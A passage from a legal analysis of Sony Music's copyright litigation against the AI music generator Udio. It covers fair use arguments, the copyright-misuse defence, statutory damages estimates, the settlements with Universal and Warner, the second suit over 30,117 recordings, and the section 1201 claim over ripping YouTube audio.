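The third theory is dilution, in which the outputs together take listeners and money away from recordings, even if no single output replaces one. The labels calculated their figure of 864,000 files a day from a May 2024 press report that Udio was making ten a second. Udio admits only that the article gave that rate. The figure is also a count of files generated, most of which may never have left Udio's website. The harm depends on how many reach streaming services and how often people play them there, because services pay artists from shared royalty pools.

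Sony's main authority is *Kadrey*, in which Chhabria wrote that training can cause harm "by helping to enable the rapid generation of countless works that compete", even if none of those works infringes. Sony does not mention that Meta won that case. It won because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this kind of harm, so Chhabria's discussion of it was not necessary to the result. Alsup rejected the theory in *Bartz*, where he compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

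Udio can make an argument that Meta could not, because section 114(b) has no equivalent for books. If Congress decided that imitating a recording is lawful, a court may hesitate to count millions of lawful imitations as harm. Sony answers that Udio made these imitations possible by copying the recordings, and that courts deciding fair use consider the effects of the copying. Sony is right that section 114(b) does not excuse the copying itself, but neither complaint explains why losses from permitted imitation should count. If they do count, Sony will still need the evidence of harm that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. That evidence may be easier to gather for music than for books, since streaming services record every play.

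### The retained library

In 2026 Sony added a claim that could survive even if training is fair use. Sony argues that keeping the copied recordings as a permanent library for training new models, testing existing ones and developing products is a separate, non-transformative use.

The argument follows *Bartz*. As Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains, Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. But he allowed Anthropic to keep digital scans of printed books it had bought. Sony therefore needs to show that Udio's copies were illegitimate from the start, so its separate claim about copying from YouTube is important here too.

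Sony also has to show what Udio does with the files. Udio had to preserve its training data as evidence once the labels sued, and keeping the files for that reason does not show that it uses them as a library. Sony's case is much stronger if Udio has trained later models on the same collection. The claim is strongest for recordings that Udio downloaded but never used in training, because Udio cannot easily justify copies that no model learned from.

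### The misuse defence

Udio argues that the labels should lose even if its copying was not fair use, because they have misused their copyrights. This defence applies when owners use copyright to gain power the law does not give them, for example by breaking antitrust law. If a court accepts the defence, it will not enforce the copyrights until the misuse ends, even if the misuse did not harm the defendant.

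Udio mainly alleges that the labels may have refused, together and through the RIAA, to deal with AI music start-ups that approached them. It also says they pressed companies that license their music to accept "no AI" terms. The evidence was thin in 2024, and Udio conceded that the facts about start-ups "have not yet come fully to light". Udio cites official findings that the major labels have used their market power against music services, but those findings do not concern AI. The precedents it cites for the defence come from the Fourth and Ninth Circuits, so they do not bind a New York court.

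Universal and Warner have since licensed Udio, so any joint refusal to license has presumably ended for those two labels. That does not disprove a boycott in 2024, but Udio would need to show that Sony took part and that the misuse has continued. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Udio's position on licence fees, because if start-ups were asking the labels for licences in 2024, demand already existed. Udio could answer that a market where the sellers refuse to sell is not the "ready market" that *Texaco* requires.

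### Rulings elsewhere and their force in New York

No judge has ruled on fair use in either suit against Udio. The 2024 case is still in discovery, and the court has adjourned all conferences without setting new dates, according to Bot Mutiny.

The New York court must follow the Supreme Court's decisions in *Warhol* and *Google v. Oracle* and the Second Circuit's in *Authors Guild* and *Texaco*, but none of these concerns AI training. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes *Ross* as the first US appellate ruling on whether such training can be fair use. *Ross* doesn't bind the New York court because it comes from the Third Circuit, and neither do *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which are trial court decisions. The judge may still find any of the three persuasive.

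The next important ruling may come from the same court, where Judge Sidney Stein had motions for summary judgment (a decision without trial) before him in October 2026 in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief arguing that *Warhol* had undermined the older decisions AI companies rely on. The technology industry takes the opposite view of training, and CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) called the litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question. Stein's decision would not bind the judge in the Udio case, but a Second Circuit ruling on appeal would.

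The parallel case against Suno in Massachusetts has produced no fair use ruling either. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno asked the court on 30 October 2026 to pause that suit, which covers more than 60,000 recordings, until it had decided summary judgment in the first. Suno has pleaded both fair use and copyright misuse, so a decision there would address nearly the same defences as Udio's.

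In *Concord v. Anthropic*, in California, music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs. Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that its users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also said it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers answered that Anthropic therefore had no justification for copying the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Udio could hardly claim that it had no particular need for recordings, since its founder had said that good outputs require high-quality music.

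At a hearing in October, Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not yet decided the motions, and her decision may be of limited use to Sony, because the publishers can challenge Claude's outputs directly, while section 114(b) largely limits Sony to challenging the training copies.

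## What Udio could owe, and how the case has changed

If Udio's fair use defence fails, the amount it owes will depend mainly on how many recordings Sony can prove Udio copied. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act ordinarily lets the court or jury award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to believe it was infringing.

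The award is per work, however many times Udio copied it. Udio may have copied "Billie Jean" when downloading it, again when converting the file and again for later models, and its customers may have generated hundreds of imitations. Sony could still collect only one award for that recording. The rule is hard on companies that train models, because they copy many different recordings and could owe a separate award for each.

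To get the higher maximum, Sony would have to show that Udio knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Sony's second complaint cites Udio's terms of service, which made users license their uploads for training, as proof that Udio knew it needed permission. That is weak evidence because companies often ask users for broad rights to avoid disputes. The labels' letter of April 2024 is better evidence, but only about copying after that date. Udio can argue that it believed training was fair use, and two federal judges have since accepted that defence for language models.

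The $200 minimum looks just as hard to reach. One of Udio's main investors told the Copyright Office in October 2023 that much of the material needed for training "will be subject to copyright". Sony also says it labels its uploads to artists' official YouTube channels with the owner's name and the ℗ symbol.

### Albums, registration and ownership

The Copyright Act treats all parts of a compilation as one work, which could reduce the number of awards. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit held that an owner who issues songs together as an album gets one award for the album. But in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it allowed an award for each song that the labels had also issued individually. Download stores have sold most major-label tracks individually for years, so Sony can probably count most of its recordings separately. The Fifth Circuit took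 a stricter view in *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications* (2024), but its decisions do not bind a New York court.

To get statutory damages for its newer recordings, Sony must also have registered each one before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. The certificates Sony says it holds do not by themselves show that it registered the recordings early enough. If Udio copied a 2010 song in early 2024 and Sony registered it in 2025, Sony could claim only its actual losses or Udio's profits. Large labels tend to register their releases promptly, so this rule will probably exclude few well-known songs from statutory damages.

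In their joint letter to the judge, *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al. v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* (2025), the labels and Udio also disputed the ownership of recordings that the labels had registered as "works made for hire", a status that makes the label the legal author. Udio replied that this status applies only if the performers were the label's employees, because sound recordings are not among the nine kinds of commissioned work that qualify. If the performers were not employees, they were the first owners.

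The labels offered their artist contracts for a tenth of the recordings, with each side choosing half of that sample, and complained that Udio wanted "a host of mini trials". Judge Hellerstein sided with Udio and ordered the labels to hand over all artist agreements on ownership for the works at issue, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein orders record labels to produce deposit copies of registered works* (2025). The contracts may not defeat many claims, since labels commonly have artists transfer their rights as a precaution. But finding and reading them takes more work with every recording in the case.

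### How many recordings?

In the March 2025 letter, the labels counted 1,670 recordings in the June 2024 complaint. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings to Udio* (2026) describes 333 as the works that remain. The other 1,337, about four-fifths of the list, presumably belonged to Universal and Warner. A notice published by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that represents Udio, wrongly gives 333 as the initial number.

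The table multiplies the number of recordings on each list by the statutory figures. The totals would apply only if Sony, or the labels together in the first row, could prove infringement, ownership and timely registration for every recording, and if each recording counted as a separate work.

| List | Recordings | At $200 (innocent) | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 (wilful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
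| June 2024 complaint | 1,670 | $334,000 | $1.25 million | $50.1 million | $250.5 million |
| First suit after the settlements | 333 | $66,600 | $249,750 | $9.99 million | $49.95 million |
| Second suit | 30,117 | $6.02 million | $22.6 million | $903.5 million | $4.52 billion |

These figures are outer limits, not forecasts. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) put the possible damages at $4.5 billion, which would require the maximum award for every recording in the second suit. The $750 column is more informative, because a court can't award less unless Udio proves that its infringement was innocent. For the 333 recordings, the minimum is almost certainly less than either side's legal fees. For the second suit, it is $22.6 million, more than twice the seed funding Udio launched with.

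### The settlements with Universal and Warner

Universal settled in October 2025 and licensed its music for a new AI service that it and Udio planned to launch in 2026. Universal describes the service as a "licensed and protected" environment. Warner settled in November. Its agreement covers both recordings and music publishing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025), and provides for a platform whose models train on "licensed and authorized music". The companies did not announce what Udio paid to end the claims.

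Udio signed more licences in 2026, with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, in January and with the publisher Kobalt in April. In June the National Music Publishers' Association announced an industry-wide deal that its president, David Israelite, called the first to value songs and recordings equally in AI training. Israelite also said Udio had accepted that it needs permission from publishers and labels. That may be true of the new service, but in April Udio was still telling the court that its earlier training was fair use.

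Sony is the only major music company without a licence deal with Udio. Its chairman, Rob Stringer, said in 2025 that "direct licensing in advance of launching new products" was the only appropriate way to build them. Udio bought its licences after it launched. Sony has not ruled out AI deals, and Stringer said it had engaged with more than 800 companies on AI and related work.

### The refused amendment and the second suit

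On 22 May 2026, Sony asked the judge for permission to expand its remaining case by asserting 30,442 recordings it had found by inspecting Udio's training data. It needed permission because the deadline for amending freely had passed in March 2025. In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), Sony Music Entertainment argued that the recordings raised the same facts as the existing claims.

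To limit the disruption, Sony suggested that the judge either extend the deadline for producing documents, then 26 June, or postpone the evidence on who owned the new recordings until both sides had filed their motions on fair use. Udio answered that expanding the suit would restart discovery for tens of thousands of works and several new parties, and would delay a decision on fair use by several months, according to Music In Africa's *Sony moves to expand Udio lawsuit with 30 000 recording claim*.

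Hellerstein refused on 29 June. He wrote that adding so many works near the close of document discovery would require substantial extra production, cause further disputes and "materially alter the scope of the case before me". He also thought it would prejudice Udio by delaying the main legal questions.

Sony's second offer would have met part of this objection. If Udio won on fair use, nobody would need to read 30,000 sets of ownership papers to decide the copying claims. But if Udio lost, the court would have faced disputes over those papers late in the case, after a long argument over the papers for only 1,670 recordings.

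The refusal kept the first case small but did not reduce what Udio could owe. Hellerstein had noted that Sony could pursue all its recordings but did not have to in that lawsuit. Three weeks later, on 20 July, Sony filed a second suit in the same court over 30,117 recordings. Seven more Sony labels joined the original three, including LaFace, Zomba and Ultra. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings* (2026) lists the same three claims as in the first case: infringement of newer recordings, infringement of pre-1972 recordings and bypassing YouTube's protections. Sony also reserves the right to add more of the recordings it matched.

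Sony had a good reason not to wait for the first case to end. A copyright owner must sue within three years, and the Second Circuit starts counting when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. In April 2024, the labels accused Udio of copying their catalogues, so by spring 2027 Udio could have argued that Sony was too late.

Music publishers had already used the same tactic against Anthropic. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Judge Hellerstein denies leave to amend to add 30,000 songs* notes that Concord and other publishers filed a second suit after Judge Eumi Lee refused to let them expand the first, and that both cases are now before Lee. Udio could object that Sony is splitting one dispute between two lawsuits, but Hellerstein's remark about separate proceedings makes that objection harder to argue.

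The first, smaller case could decide most of the second. Both concern the same training process, so a final ruling on fair use in the first would probably settle that question in the second. One exception is Sony's argument that Udio keeps a permanent library of recordings. The amended complaint of October 2025, which still governs the first case, alleges only that Udio copied the recordings to train its models. Sony might therefore be able to make the library argument in the second case even if it lost the first.

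### The claim about YouTube

Udio could win on fair use and still owe damages for how it obtained the audio. On 6 October 2025, before Universal and Warner settled, all twelve labels added a claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's technical protections. UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges, citing Udio's written answers in discovery, that Udio used a program called YT-DLP for stream ripping (saving a permanent file of audio that a service offers only for streaming). A month before the amendment, the International Confederation of Music Publishers had shown *Billboard* datasets that, according to the labels, documented the copying.

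The claim concerns YouTube's "rolling cipher". Each video has two web addresses, one for the page a viewer visits and a hidden one for the media file. YouTube encrypts the hidden address with an algorithm it changes periodically, which makes it harder for outside software to fetch the file. A viewer can play the video but, according to the labels, cannot ordinarily save an unrestricted copy. Paying subscribers can download videos within tight limits.

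#### Access or copying?

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, such as a password on a paid song, but does not forbid bypassing one that only prevents copying, such as a block on saving a song the listener can already play. It also forbids supplying tools made to defeat either kind of measure, but the labels accuse Udio of using such a tool, not supplying one. Their Section 1201 claim therefore fails if the rolling cipher only prevents copying.

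Udio asked the court to dismiss the claim on that ground. The labels replied that one measure can control both access and copying and compared the cipher to the encryption on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated that encryption as an access control, even though DVD buyers could lawfully watch the discs on a licensed player. Udio said YouTube's system works differently.

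The comparison with encrypted DVDs is imperfect, because they need a licensed player, while YouTube plays most music free in an ordinary browser. Still, the statutory test is whether a measure normally requires some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. If a browser has to decode the hidden address before it can play a song, Sony has a reasonable argument that the cipher meets this test. The complaint does not give the technical details needed to settle the question.

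Judge Hellerstein, in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, let the claim proceed on 15 April 2026 because the labels had plausibly alleged that Udio bypassed an access control. He had to accept their factual allegations as true at that stage. He left how to classify the cipher for "a greater factual record" and said Udio could raise its argument again. He also noted that *Yout v. RIAA*, a dispute over a stream-ripping service, was still pending in the Second Circuit. A ruling there could settle the question for New York courts.

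Independent recording artists are pursuing a similar claim against Udio in a proposed class action before Hellerstein. It survived a motion to dismiss in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), but the court dismissed their claims about derivative works and Tennessee consumer law.

According to Music Business Worldwide, Udio admitted in its April 2026 answer that it had "obtained audio data from YouTube for use as training data", but argued that downloading publicly available videos is not unlawful. The admission largely settles where much of the audio came from. Udio did not concede that it bypassed an access control, and its best argument that it didn't is that anyone can play the videos.

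Sony seems to have noticed the weakness. The amended complaint described YouTube's measures as protection against "unauthorized downloading and copying", which is close to Udio's own description. In the second complaint, Sony changed this to "unauthorized access to and copying of" its recordings, and made similar changes elsewhere. The new wording fits the statute better, but the complaint's technical account of the cipher has barely changed.

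#### Why fair use may not help

Sony argues that bypassing an access control is a separate violation from infringement, regardless of what the copy was for. It cites *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2024 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for the principle that fair use does not guarantee access by the user's preferred method. The principle comes from *Corley*, which binds the New York court, so Sony has a strong argument if the cipher is an access control.

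Sony asks for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and the statutory minimum is $200. At one act per recording, the maximum would be $832,500 for the 333 recordings and about $75.3 million for the 30,117. The number of acts could differ, because Udio might have downloaded several copies of the same song or obtained some songs elsewhere, and it could argue that one automated run was a single act. The larger total is less than 2% of the maximum for wilful copyright infringement in the second suit, but Udio could owe it even if it wins on fair use.

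### Both suits in December 2026

Judge Jeannette A. Vargas now presides over the first suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony Music a Sample of Its Prompt and Output* (2026). Hellerstein was still handling it on 29 June, when he refused the amendment. He was also still handling the independent artists' case on 17 August, when he ruled against the artists (Hellerstein, *Order and Opinion Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration*, 2026).

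The first suit has moved more slowly than Hellerstein hoped. The deadline for producing documents moved from 26 June to 25 August, after which both sides were expected to seek summary judgment on fair use. The court had already granted ten extensions before it postponed the log sample to 18 December. All conferences are adjourned indefinitely, and no date for summary judgment or trial has been reported. The second suit has no reported rulings or trial date.
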